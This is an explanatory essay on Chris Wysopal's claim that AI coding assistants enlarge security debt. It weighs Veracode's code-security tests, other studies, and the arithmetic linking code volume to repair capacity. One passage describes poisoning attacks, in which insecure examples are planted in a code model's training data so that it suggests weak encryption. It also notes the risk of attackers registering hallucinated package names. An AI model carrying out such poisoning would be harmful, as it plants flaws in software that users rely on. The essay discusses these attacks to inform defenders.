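# Chris Wysopal's argument that AI coding assistants multiply vulnerabilities and security debt

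## Who Chris Wysopal is and what he argues

Chris Wysopal is an American software security researcher and a co-founder of Veracode, a company that tests other organisations' software for security weaknesses. Since 2024 he has argued in talks, interviews and articles that AI coding tools will leave organisations with more of these weaknesses than they can repair. One of his reasons is that language models learned to program from public code that is full of mistakes. He also argues that developers with these tools produce much more code, that the people and processes that check it do not speed up to match, and that developers tend to trust what the tools produce.

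Wysopal has held from the start that AI-written and human-written code are about equally insecure, line for line, and that the trouble comes from having so much more code. He mostly does not claim that AI writes worse code than people do.

In the 1990s Wysopal belonged to the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a Boston group of hackers who looked for flaws in widely used software and made them public. Members of the group testified to the US Senate in May 1998. Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025), a podcast interview with Wysopal, opens with their warning that a few hackers could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He later ran research and development at @stake, a security consultancy that Symantec bought, and co-founded Veracode in 2006. Wysopal (2007) explained in *The Truth About Software Security*, a mailing-list thread, that @stake had developed Veracode's technology and that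 Veracode bought it after Symantec's takeover. He was still Veracode's chief technology officer (CTO) when he spoke at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. He is now its Chief Security Evangelist, a job that consists largely of speaking for the company and its view of good practice.

### Terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that an attacker could use. In SQL injection, a program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a command instead of a name can read or change the data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered public catalogue of types of flaw, in which SQL injection is number 89. The OWASP Top 10, published by a non-profit foundation, is a much shorter list of the most serious categories of risk in web applications. Veracode's author page, *Chris Wysopal*, lists him as one of 41 contributors to a comparable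 shortlist drawn from the CWE, the first "Top 25" of dangerous programming errors.

Static analysis tools scan code for known patterns of flaws without running it. Each finding is a suspected vulnerability, and someone still has to determine whether an attacker could exploit it.

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, uses a language model to write or edit code on request. Vibe coding, a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it closely.

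Security debt is the flaws an organisation has left unfixed. Veracode counts only flaws more than a year old, according to one of its posts on SecuritySenses, a site that lists security companies' publications. Wysopal was using the idea long before language models wrote code. In early blog posts he compared "application security debt" to technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later, and he proposed interest rates and a financial model to estimate its cost.

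### How the argument developed, 2024 to 2026

Wysopal made the case in August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, in a talk titled "From HAL to HALT: Thwarting Skynet's Siblings in the GenAI Coding Era". His main point was that models write code the way software developers do, and "developers don't write secure code" (SC Media, 2024). Much of the models' training data is open-source software, which he said "ages like milk". Organisations were already introducing flaws faster than they fixed them, and each developer could now write perhaps 50% more code.

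He also had two worries about future models. Attackers might publish fake open-source projects full of insecure code for models to learn from. And as AI wrote a larger share of the world's code, new models would increasingly train on the output of older ones, including their mistakes. Both worries were speculative at the time, and TechTarget's *Veracode highlights security risks of GenAI coding tools* (2024) noted that the planted-code attack had not yet appeared.

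Press accounts of the talk differ on whether AI code is worse than human code. SC Media's reporter wrote that AI code is less secure, and that a New York University study had found Copilot's code 41% more likely to contain vulnerabilities. TechTarget reported 41% as the share of Copilot's code that contained known vulnerabilities, which is not a comparison with human code. Wysopal's own words fit TechTarget's version. He put the vulnerable share of generated code at 30% to 40% and called it "quite similar to what human-generated code has". In another interview that year, for CRN's *GenAI Risks To Software Security On The Rise*, he said that multiple studies had found AI code "about as secure as human written code".

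Wysopal had already made the argument from volume before the talk, in a preview interview, Tanium's *Can We Really ‘Ignore’ GenAI’s Vulnerable Code?* (2024). He supposed that AI code had half as many flaws per line as human code, but that each developer produced three times as much code. The organisation would still end up with a bigger problem (one and a half times as many flaws, on these figures). He even advised companies to "ignore" the fact that the tools write vulnerable code, since they already ignore that their developers do, and to put the effort into testing and fixing everything.

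In 2025, Wysopal began citing a Veracode test that gave more than 100 language models 80 short programming tasks. About 45% of the time, the resulting code contained a vulnerability. He discussed the result in several podcasts and videos, including CyberScoop's *Veracode’s Chris Wysopal on the security issues with AI code development*, where he called for more testing and better training data. He told Strike Graph that the rate was very similar to that of human developers, but gave no figure for people attempting the same tasks. Strike Graph's podcast host was less careful, describing AI as "exactly matching human error rates" and calling a threefold speed-up in coding a conservative figure. Wysopal himself estimated a speed-up of 1.5 to two times, which he thought might reach five times within a year.

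Wysopal raised two new points in his 2025 interviews. He told Strike Graph that if code arrives faster and its flaw density stays the same, there are more vulnerabilities each week or month, so testing and repair have to speed up too. He also thought vibe coding was not "ready for prime time". It frightened him that people with little or no programming experience were building applications that nobody would test or fix. He did not object to a small program that someone runs on their own computer, as long as it held no personal data and stayed off the internet.

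By spring 2026, AI had also become good at finding flaws. In Veracode's *What RSAC 2026 Actually Told Us About Your Security Debt* (2026), Wysopal described a conference panel he had moderated, which kept returning to the question of whether AI creates new risk or reveals existing risk. Either could increase the number of known vulnerabilities. Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately* quotes him as saying of the old flaws, "We are compressing time", meaning that years of neglected problems were surfacing within months. He did not conclude that defenders should have less AI. Around the middle of the year, he signed an open letter called Free Fable and explained why in a post that SecuritySenses lists under a title calling restrictions on AI code security tools "the Wrong Answer".

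The fullest written version of his position is his 2026 CyberScoop article, *AI-generated code has made security debt a governance problem*. He puts speed first in it, asking security teams to measure what he calls risk velocity, meaning how quickly an organisation creates new software risk and how quickly it can remove it. Teams have traditionally counted vulnerabilities and reported whether the count was going up or down. He still discusses the insecure coding patterns that models produce, introducing them as "familiar failure modes", but no longer mentions his 2024 worries about poisoned training data and models learning from models. Most of the article is about management: where AI-written code enters a company, which tests it must pass, and what record the company keeps. A first-person post on Veracode's blog, *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control*, covers nearly the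 same ground and describes the shift more bluntly, as AI turning the insecurity of the code people have always written into "a throughput problem".

On 19 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published another opinion piece by Wysopal, *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. Its title reflects the same theme of a security gap that grows as coding speeds up.

Wysopal's argument has changed more in emphasis than in content. In 2024 he led with the flaws in AI-generated code and used the volume of code to show why they mattered. By 2026 he took flawed code as a given, as it always was with human programmers, and asked whether an organisation can control how fast it arrives. The test results may have pushed him that way, though he has not said so. Veracode's security pass rate, the share of its test tasks in which a model's code shows no flaw of the type tested for, has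 hardly moved, and stood at 56% in July 2026, according to Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026).

### The premises

Put together from these statements, with the CyberScoop article as the main text, the argument runs as follows.

1. Language models reproduce insecure patterns from the code they learned from. Wysopal's examples include weak checks on what users type in, unsafe login procedures, and passwords or keys written directly into the program. Models also lack context, such as which customers may see which data.

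2. Coding assistants raise the volume of code that developers produce.

3. The capacity to review, test and repair code does not keep up. Many organisations still depend on controls designed for slower development, and they were finding more flaws than they could fix before the tools arrived.

4. Developers trust code they do not understand. Under deadline pressure they accept something that works without knowing how, and successful tests of its function give them misplaced confidence in its security.

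Therefore security debt grows.

The list does not compare AI with human programmers. The argument needs AI code to contain some flaws, which hardly anyone would deny, but it does not need more of them per line than before. Wysopal says in the CyberScoop article that even where AI code is comparable to human code line by line, "the total risk can rise because the volume of change is higher". Showing that the newest models write slightly safer code than the average developer would therefore not answer his argument. In his 2024 example, the amount of code triples, so flaw density would have to fall to a third of its old level to keep the number of new flaws the same.

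The argument therefore depends heavily on the capacity to review and repair code. New flaws are not yet security debt in Veracode's sense, so a team that introduced twice as many but fixed them all within eleven months would not end the year with more debt. The claim about trust matters here too. Developers who believe the code is sound have little reason to check it, so a company's real capacity for review may be smaller than its staffing suggests. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the extra code is used. Code adds to an organisation's risk only if somebody puts it into use, and much of what people make with these tools may be prototypes that they throw away.

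I read Wysopal's conclusion as more a conditional warning than a forecast, because he told CRN that AI would make software security worse "without a counter to this". The counter he has in mind is largely AI that repairs code. If automated repair became as fast and reliable as he hopes, repair capacity would no longer lag behind and his conclusion would no longer follow. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which covers the company's own customers, found security debt at 82% of organisations, up from 74% a year earlier. This rise would be expected if Wysopal is right, but it does not by itself show that AI-written code is the cause.

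### Veracode's interest

Veracode sells code scanning and an automated repair tool, Veracode Fix, so the evidence Wysopal cites from the company and the remedies he proposes serve its business. This is a reason to check his claims against other people's data, but it doesn't refute them. He has been open about his bias. On a mailing list in 2007, he declined to discuss the merits of Veracode's service "since I am biased".

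Wysopal concedes that AI code is no worse than human code, but I would not give this much weight as a statement against interest, because a company that sells scanning and repair benefits as much from a customer with twice the code as from one with worse code. His interest is clearer in what he says about tools. Veracode judged the models' code with its own static analysis product, and in September 2025 Wysopal told Strike Graph that static analysis was better than a language model at finding vulnerabilities, though he allowed that this could change. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and a post by Veracode's Joe Ariganello, listed on SecuritySenses, discussed whether customers still needed static analysis.

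## Whether models reproduce the flaws in public code

Wysopal's first premise is that the flaws come from the code models learn from. A language model learns to program by predicting what comes next at each point in an enormous amount of existing code, mostly from public sites such as GitHub. The more often a pattern appears in that code, the more likely the model is to write it. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) says a model "learns from frequency, not correctness". Many public projects contain flaws that nobody has repaired, and a few, such as WebGoat, are insecure on purpose. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) says it is unlikely that anyone labels these examples as secure or insecure before training.

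One of the example tasks in that report is a small database query. A program has to fetch the record of a user whose ID a visitor has typed in. A programmer could write this in two ways:

```python
# Joining strings (unsafe)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Parameterised query (safe)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

If the visitor types `42`, both versions fetch user 42. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first version sends the database the condition `id = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second half is always true, so the database returns every user's record. In the safe version, the question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the visitor's text separately. It looks for a user with that text as an ID and finds none.

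An ordinary test would check that user 42's record comes back, and both versions would pass. AI companies also train models by rewarding code that passes tests. Veracode points out that secure and insecure code often produce the same output for typical inputs, so this training rewards both equally unless someone adds a test that attacks the program.

Wysopal also says that models lack context, which is a separate problem from reproducing flaws in public code. Suppose a developer asks for a page that shows an invoice when given its number. The model can write a page that works but lets any customer read any other customer's invoices, because the request didn't specify who may see them. A new employee who didn't know the company's rules might make the same mistake.

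In 2024, Wysopal feared a feedback loop in which new models learn from the flawed output of older ones. Veracode's results so far show little sign of it. Models' scores in its tests were flat for a year and then rose, while AI was writing a growing share of the world's code. This is only weak evidence against the worry, since AI companies can choose what they train on, and better training methods could hide some of the damage from worse data.

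Models also sometimes tell developers to install a package (a ready-made piece of software) that does not exist, a mistake they can't have copied from anyone. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it, so that anyone who follows the advice installs it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist.

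### Veracode's test

Most of Wysopal's evidence for the premise comes from Veracode's test. Its 80 tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Each task gives the model a single function with part of the code missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The instructions do not mention security. Veracode discards code that does not compile and uses its own static analysis tool to check the rest for the type of flaw the task was designed to expose.

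Two of the four types are SQL injection and the use of weak cryptography, such as an outdated encryption algorithm. The third is cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's text without making it harmless first, so an attacker can plant a script that runs in other people's browsers. The fourth is log injection, in which a program copies a visitor's text into its activity log unfiltered, so the visitor can forge entries. Veracode picked these because each task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and because its scanner detects them accurately. Veracode did not check whether the code did what the comment described, so a model could in theory pass by leaving out the risky step, but this was extremely rare in a small sample checked by hand.

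In July 2025, the average security pass rate across more than 100 models was 55%. Newer and larger models did barely better than older and smaller ones. That October, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored higher than the rest. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, against 52% for GPT-5-chat, which does not reason this way. Other companies' models stayed between 49% and 59%.

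The lead was gone by spring 2026, when the average was again 55% and Veracode found no meaningful difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 5.2 and the older GPT-4.1. In July 2026, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) added 11 new models and reported an average of 56%, with the best model, GPT-5.5, at 68%. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average rose to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

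Scores vary enormously by type of flaw, which the averages don't show. The table's July 2026 scores by type come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report. The October 2026 scores come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blogger's close reading of the results. The last column is the simple mean of the four scores before it.

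| Edition | Reported average | Cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Mean of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 47.9% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% | 49% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% | 49.3% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% | 50.4% |

### Why some flaws are harder to avoid

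A model can avoid SQL injection by always writing parameterised queries. It doesn't have to trace where the input came from, because a parameterised query is correct for any source. Similarly, a model can choose a good cryptographic algorithm and use it everywhere.

To prevent cross-site scripting and log injection, a model has to work out which variables hold text from outside the program. A visitor's comment might pass through several functions and a database before the program displays it, and someone has to trace that whole route to know that the comment is still dangerous. Veracode's tasks give the model only one function, and Veracode acknowledges that models "have no way of determining this information" from what they receive. Models sometimes sanitize a variable anyway, often because its name, such as "username", suggests that it holds user input.

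The low scores therefore result partly from how Veracode set up the test. A cautious programmer could still treat every variable as suspect, and for web pages this is often easy. Vonk notes that cross-site scripting usually has a standard fix, such as a browser command that inserts text as plain text instead of code, and that modern frameworks often apply it by default. He thinks this is why the cross-site scripting score has begun to move while the log injection score has not.

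Wysopal is also cautious about the better scores on cross-site scripting. According to Vonk, he told TechTarget that a model must identify which inputs come from the user and trace where they end up, and that the scores do not yet prove that models can do this.

Because of this split, the overall average also depends on the mix of tasks. A model that got every SQL and cryptography task right and failed everything else would score 50%. If Veracode had tested only those two types, it would have reported that models write secure code about 85% of the time, and with only the other two, about 15%. The 45% failure rate is therefore specific to this mix of tasks, all of which give the model an opportunity to introduce a vulnerability, and is weak evidence of how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Veracode itself has generalized the result, writing that "nearly half of all AI-generated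 code" contains known vulnerabilities.

The scores also count against the frequency explanation. According to the spring update, for example, models write SQL queries open to injection because they have seen thousands made by joining strings and far fewer parameterised ones. But in the same update, the models chose the safe query 82% of the time. Either safe queries are more common in the training data than Veracode supposes, or something besides frequency matters. Most of the failures are in the two types where the model lacked information, and those can be explained without bad examples.

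### How much the October gain means

If each type of flaw accounts for a quarter of the tasks, the overall average should be close to the mean of the four types' scores, but it isn't in any edition. Vonk noticed that the October scores by type average 50.4%, nearly 12 points below the reported 62%, and found no explanation in what Veracode published. The earlier editions have gaps of six or seven points.

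Veracode leaves code that fails to compile out of the security check, which could change the mix of tasks checked. That might account for some of the gap in 2025, but by 2026 nearly all the code compiled. For the October scores to yield 62%, about two thirds of the checked tasks would have to involve SQL or cryptography, but only half do in the published design.

A likelier explanation is that the two sets of figures cover different models. Vonk averaged the scores of the 18 models on the October leaderboard and got 62.1%, so the headline figure seems to cover only those models. The scores by type may also include older models that Veracode has tested. The July figures fit this explanation. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) puts the two runners-up at 62%. Combined with Veracode's published scores, that implies an average of between 54% and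 58% for the 11 new models, a range that includes the overall figure of 56%. But *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), Veracode's summary of the same report, gives averages of only 53%, 51% and 51% for large, medium and small models, all below the overall figure.

This explanation also has problems. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) presents the 56% as an average across more than 100 models, and the first edition, which had no earlier results to mix in, already showed a gap.

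If the October scores by type cover only the 18 new models, they average only about one point higher than in July, which makes the reported six-point rise hard to believe. If they include years of older models, those would lower the scores, and the newest models could avoid cross-site scripting much more than 18% of the time. Either way, Veracode tested different groups of models, 11 in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from which models it tested.

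Veracode described the 73% as breaking a "previous high of 68%", the best score in July 2026. But GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, and Veracode's own July summary had mentioned it. Each of the test's 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the best score has risen by only about one task in a year.

### Objections to the test

Veracode tested models on their own, without the tools that programmers now use with them. A coding agent can open the other files in a project, run a scanner, and correct its work before anyone sees it. Veracode says its results do not cover agents or human review. The scores therefore describe the models' output before any checking, and a company that checks its code well would end up with fewer flaws.

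Agents may also weaken Veracode's 2025 claim that language models were unlikely ever to trace data through a whole application by themselves. The claim now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic has since used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software in real use, including bugs unnoticed for decades. Some such flaws are hard to find without following data between parts of a program. Veracode has a commercial reason to doubt these tools, which could badly hurt its core business, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. Still, a model that can find flaws when asked may not look for them while writing a function.

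The test also covers only four types of flaw. Veracode left out flaws that depend on knowledge of the particular application, because a model given one function could not be expected to have that knowledge. This was reasonable, but the test doesn't cover Wysopal's example of who may see which data. It also doesn't cover passwords written into the program, another of his examples.

Veracode didn't give the 80 tasks to human programmers, so the test can't support Wysopal's view that people fail at about the same rate. People might do better on the log injection tasks because they suspect a trap, or worse because, like the models, they see only one function.

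### Tests by other researchers

In the best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues used a similar method. They gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a serious flaw was possible, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. They also varied the code around one of the SQL tasks. Whether the file already contained a safe or an unsafe query seemed to matter most, because Copilot tended to continue in the same style. A company with a lot of old, insecure code might therefore get more insecure code from an assistant, whatever the model learned in training.

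Later researchers addressed some weaknesses of scanning short snippets. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) asked models to write 392 small server applications, tested whether each one worked, and then attacked it. A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a scanner's warning. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs about 60% of the time, and the attacks succeeded against roughly half of each model's working programs. This is close to Veracode's failure rate, but the tasks and flaws differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

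In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 requests for new features in open-source projects and let them use all of each project's code. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. Access to the rest of the code was not enough to make the solutions reliably secure, even with hints about the possible vulnerability.

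The 10.5% figure comes from unusually dangerous tasks, though, because the researchers chose requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. The study therefore can't be used to tell whether agents are worse than people, since the people had failed on every task.

These studies are good evidence that working code from an AI is often insecure, and they used different methods and tools from Veracode's. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how often the best agents now make such mistakes.

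### Whether the training data is the cause

Veracode calls its explanation a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Models from different companies make similar mistakes, which would make sense if they were all trained on much the same public code. They also do far worse in Java, where the pass rate was 28.5% in the first edition, against 55% to 62% in the other languages. Java was widely used on servers before programmers recognised SQL injection as a danger, so there may be more old, unsafe Java code to learn from. But Veracode didn't count the unsafe examples in each language, and Java tasks might be harder for other reasons.

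Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed what a model learned. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster and colleagues (2021) planted insecure examples in the training data of code-completion models, which then suggested insecure choices such as a weak mode of encryption. Wysopal warned about this kind of attack in 2024. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes small add-ons to a language model, trained on pairs of programs, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Without an add-on, the model wrote secure code 59% of the time in tests. An add-on that favoured the repaired programs raised this to 92%, and one that favoured the flawed programs lowered it to 37%.

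So insecure examples can make a model write insecure code, but it is unclear how much of the insecure code that models write today is due to them. A direct test would be to train two large models identically, except that one never saw insecure public code. No such experiment seems to have been published. It would be very expensive, and someone would first have to identify the insecure code.

The same experiments suggest that a model need not keep the patterns it learned from public code. He and Vechev changed their model's behaviour considerably with a small amount of well-chosen training. The 20-point difference between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5-chat also suggests that what a company does after the first stage of training can matter a great deal, though Veracode does not know what OpenAI did. In July 2026 reasoning models as a group scored 56% and the others 51%, so reasoning alone does not guarantee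 a large improvement. Veracode suspects that the problem is partly commercial, because companies compete on how quickly their models produce working code and customers rarely notice the vulnerabilities until much later.

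## How more code can become more security debt

Because Wysopal's argument rests mainly on the volume of code, it depends on how fast flaws arrive and how fast people repair them.

### The arithmetic

The number of new flaws an organisation creates each month equals the amount of code it produces times the flaw density of that code. Its backlog of open flaws grows by the number of new flaws minus the number it fixes. Any flaw still open after a year counts as security debt.

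Suppose a company creates 100 new flaws a month and fixes 90, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. Its developers then start using coding assistants and write twice as much code at the same flaw density, while the company still fixes 90 flaws a month. The backlog now grows by 110 a month. Doubling the code has made the backlog grow eleven times as fast, because the company creates 100 more flaws a month without fixing any more.

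| Illustrative case | New flaws a month | Fixes a month | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistants | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Twice the code, same density | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| Twice the code, density 10% lower | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Twice the code, density halved | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Twice the code, twice the fixes | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Twice the code, 190 fixes | 200 | 190 | 10 |

A 10% fall in density would help very little. To return to the original growth rate, the company would have to halve the density or make 190 fixes a month.

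Wysopal's risk velocity compares new flaws with fixes in this way, though he gives no formula in his CyberScoop article. The measure's main advantage over a count of open flaws is that it gives an earlier warning. If the company in the example already had 5,000 open flaws, it would have 5,110 a month after the change. It would be creating flaws twice as fast as before, but the total would have risen by only 2%.

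Risk velocity is hard to measure, though. A company knows only about the flaws it finds, so a better scanner can make it look as if developers have started writing worse code. Flaws also differ greatly in importance. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring and security software, found that only 18% of vulnerabilities labelled "critical" were still critical once it considered how the application runs. Wysopal wants companies to concentrate on the dangerous flaws, and Veracode (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is not about fixing everything". A company that followed this advice could become safer while its total debt grew.

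The example also assumes that the company fixes the same number of flaws each month, however many are open. Suppose instead that it fixes 10% of its open flaws each month. With 100 new flaws a month, the backlog would level off at 1,000, because the company would then be fixing 100 a month. With 200 new flaws a month, it would level off at 2,000. Doubling the code would then double the backlog but not keep it growing. However, the company would have to fix twice as many flaws a month, and Wysopal is worried about companies that can't do that.

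### Veracode's figures on security debt

The 2026 *State of Software Security* is the main source of data on these backlogs. It draws on 141 million raw findings from 1.6 million applications that Veracode tested for companies of all sizes, software suppliers, outsourcing firms and open-source projects. These organisations use Veracode's platform, so they are not a random sample.

Veracode found that the share of organisations with security debt rose from 74% to 82%, and that 60% had critical debt, up from 50% a year earlier. Critical debt consists of old flaws that are both severe and highly exploitable. Among applications in use for at least a year, 49% had security debt, up from 42%.

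These percentages measure how many organisations and applications have any debt at all. An organisation with one old flaw counts the same as one with 10,000, so the figures don't show how fast the backlogs are growing.

Veracode's data on repairs are closer to what the argument needs. Wysopal told his Black Hat audience in 2024 that only about 20% of applications fixed more than 10% of their flaws in an average month, according to SC Media. This seems to have hardly changed. The 2026 report has a chart of monthly fix rates with nine values marked on it, which appear to divide the applications into tenths. If so, the fastest fifth of applications fix at least 10.6% of their flaws a month, and the application in the middle fixes 4.4%. (The report's text puts "median organizations" at around 10%, without explaining the difference.)

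At these speeds, half of all flaws are still open after 243 days and about 42% after a year. If those rates held, a company with 100 new flaws a month would, after a year, start adding about 42 flaws a month to its debt. With twice the code, it would add about 84.

Veracode acknowledges that it did not measure AI's effect on security debt, because nobody reliably labels AI-written code. Its other explanations for the rise in debt include more thorough testing, faster releases and more complex applications. The age of applications may also matter. Wysopal said in 2024 that applications gain new flaws at a higher rate as they get older, perhaps because the original developers have left.

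Third-party components, mostly open-source libraries that a company builds into its own software, account for 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt. Wysopal points out that coding assistants can make this worse by recommending outdated libraries. But the flaws are in code that somebody else published, and companies were slow to replace such code long before AI.

Some of the report's other figures don't suggest a large increase in new flaws. The share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%, and the share with a high-severity flaw fell from 56% to 51%. Veracode emphasises a 36% "surge" in high-risk vulnerabilities, but this is a rise in their share of all flaws, from 8.3% to 11.3%, so their number may have changed by a different amount. Veracode suggests in one chapter that AI coding tools may be partly responsible for the rise, and in another it calls the cause "likely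 supply chain related".

The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. Flaws have to be a year old to count as debt, so a 2026 report mostly covers flaws from early 2025 or before. Developers had been using AI autocomplete since 2022, but agents that write whole features became common only during 2025. If agents have greatly increased security debt, the 2027 edition is the first that could show it clearly.

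### How much more code there is

According to Veracode, AI coding tools now write roughly half of the code that developers save to a project at companies that have adopted them. Some of that code replaces code that people would otherwise have written, so the total amount has not necessarily doubled. Replacing human code with AI code adds no flaws if both have the same flaw density, so Wysopal's argument depends on the extra code, beyond what people would have written without the tools.

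*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the extra code at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, the proposed changes that colleagues review before they become part of a program. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the typical one grew from 35 lines to 61. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. If all of those had been additional work, the number of pull requests would have risen about tenfold instead of doubling, so AI must also have replaced most of the work that people would otherwise have done themselves.

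The researchers attributed only part of the doubling to AI. Their main estimate is a 46% increase, which they reached by comparing developers within the same month to remove company-wide trends. They also regard the company as a favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. In projects started before 2022, where much of a company's old debt is likely to be, the increase was only about 12% and was not statistically significant.

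The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but weak evidence about security. Developers reverse a change when they notice that something is wrong, and insecure code often works well in normal use. He and colleagues did not measure vulnerabilities, and they warn that their measures of quality miss defects.

The study's findings on review support Wysopal's premise that checking doesn't keep up with the amount of code. The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Whether checking became less effective overall depends on how well the AI reviewers find flaws,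 which the study did not test.

### Code that nobody releases

A much larger study suggests that a lot of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. With all the types of tool studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

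Unreleased code carries little risk, but it can still do harm. For example, anyone can read a password left in a public project, even if nobody releases the program.

If new flaws increased only as much as releases, the company in the illustration would have 130 a month instead of 200. With 90 fixes, its backlog would grow by 40 a month, still four times the original rate. But a 23% fall in flaw density would cancel the increase in new flaws, compared with the 50% fall needed if they doubled along with the code. Modest improvements in the models would therefore weaken Wysopal's argument much more if most of the extra code goes unused.

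But the number of releases probably understates the increase in code that people use. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how much code each release contained, and one new version can include months of changes. They also left out most software that companies build for their own use. A company that runs a web service can put approved changes into use continuously, without packaging them as a release. The company in the study by He and colleagues sells such a service, and it still accepted about 85% of its pull requests at the end of the study period.

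App store data are another reason to doubt the harm. Apple's store gained about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the rise began in 2025. But total use of new apps did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The apps with few ratings may well include the untested, vibe-coded ones that worry Wysopal, but a flaw in an app with hardly any users can't hurt many people.

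Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it, and they expect AI to take over more of that work. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises companies to look for places where AI can relieve the bottleneck. This would let companies release more of the code they write. But some of that human work, such as review, also catches flaws, so companies that speed it up could release more flaws too, unless the automated checks are as good as the human ones.

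### Evidence from companies and published vulnerabilities

Apiiro sells tools for finding and fixing security risks in code. Its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (Nussbaum, 2025) reported that developers with AI assistants at Fortune 50 companies made three to four times as many commits as those without. It also reported that AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024.

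The two numbers in the title measure different things, so they don't show that AI code has at least two and a half times the normal flaw density, as the title seems to imply. The fourfold figure compares developers who used AI with developers who didn't, while the tenfold figure compares two months. If many more developers began using assistants in those six months, findings in AI-generated code would have risen even if its flaw density stayed the same. Nussbaum also says AI-assisted teams produced ten times more findings, but doesn't give the numbers behind the comparison.

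It is also unclear whose code Apiiro studied. Nussbaum describes several Fortune 50 companies and a variety of assistants. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes a single Fortune 20 company where more than 7,000 developers used GitHub Copilot or worked alongside people who did. The findings come from a vendor, and Nussbaum ends by recommending Apiiro's own AI security agent. Nobody has shown how many of the findings an attacker could exploit.

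Researchers at Georgia Tech have taken a more careful approach, starting from vulnerabilities that are already public. The CVE list numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products (unlike the CWE, which numbers types of flaw). According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the project's software first looks for the change that repaired each vulnerability. It then searches the code's history for the previous change to the repaired lines and checks whether that change has an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Finally, the software uses a language model to check whether that change introduced the vulnerability.

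Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the researchers found six such CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* page lists a total of 78, from 46,831 security advisories between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. The team rated 43 of the 78 critical or high severity.

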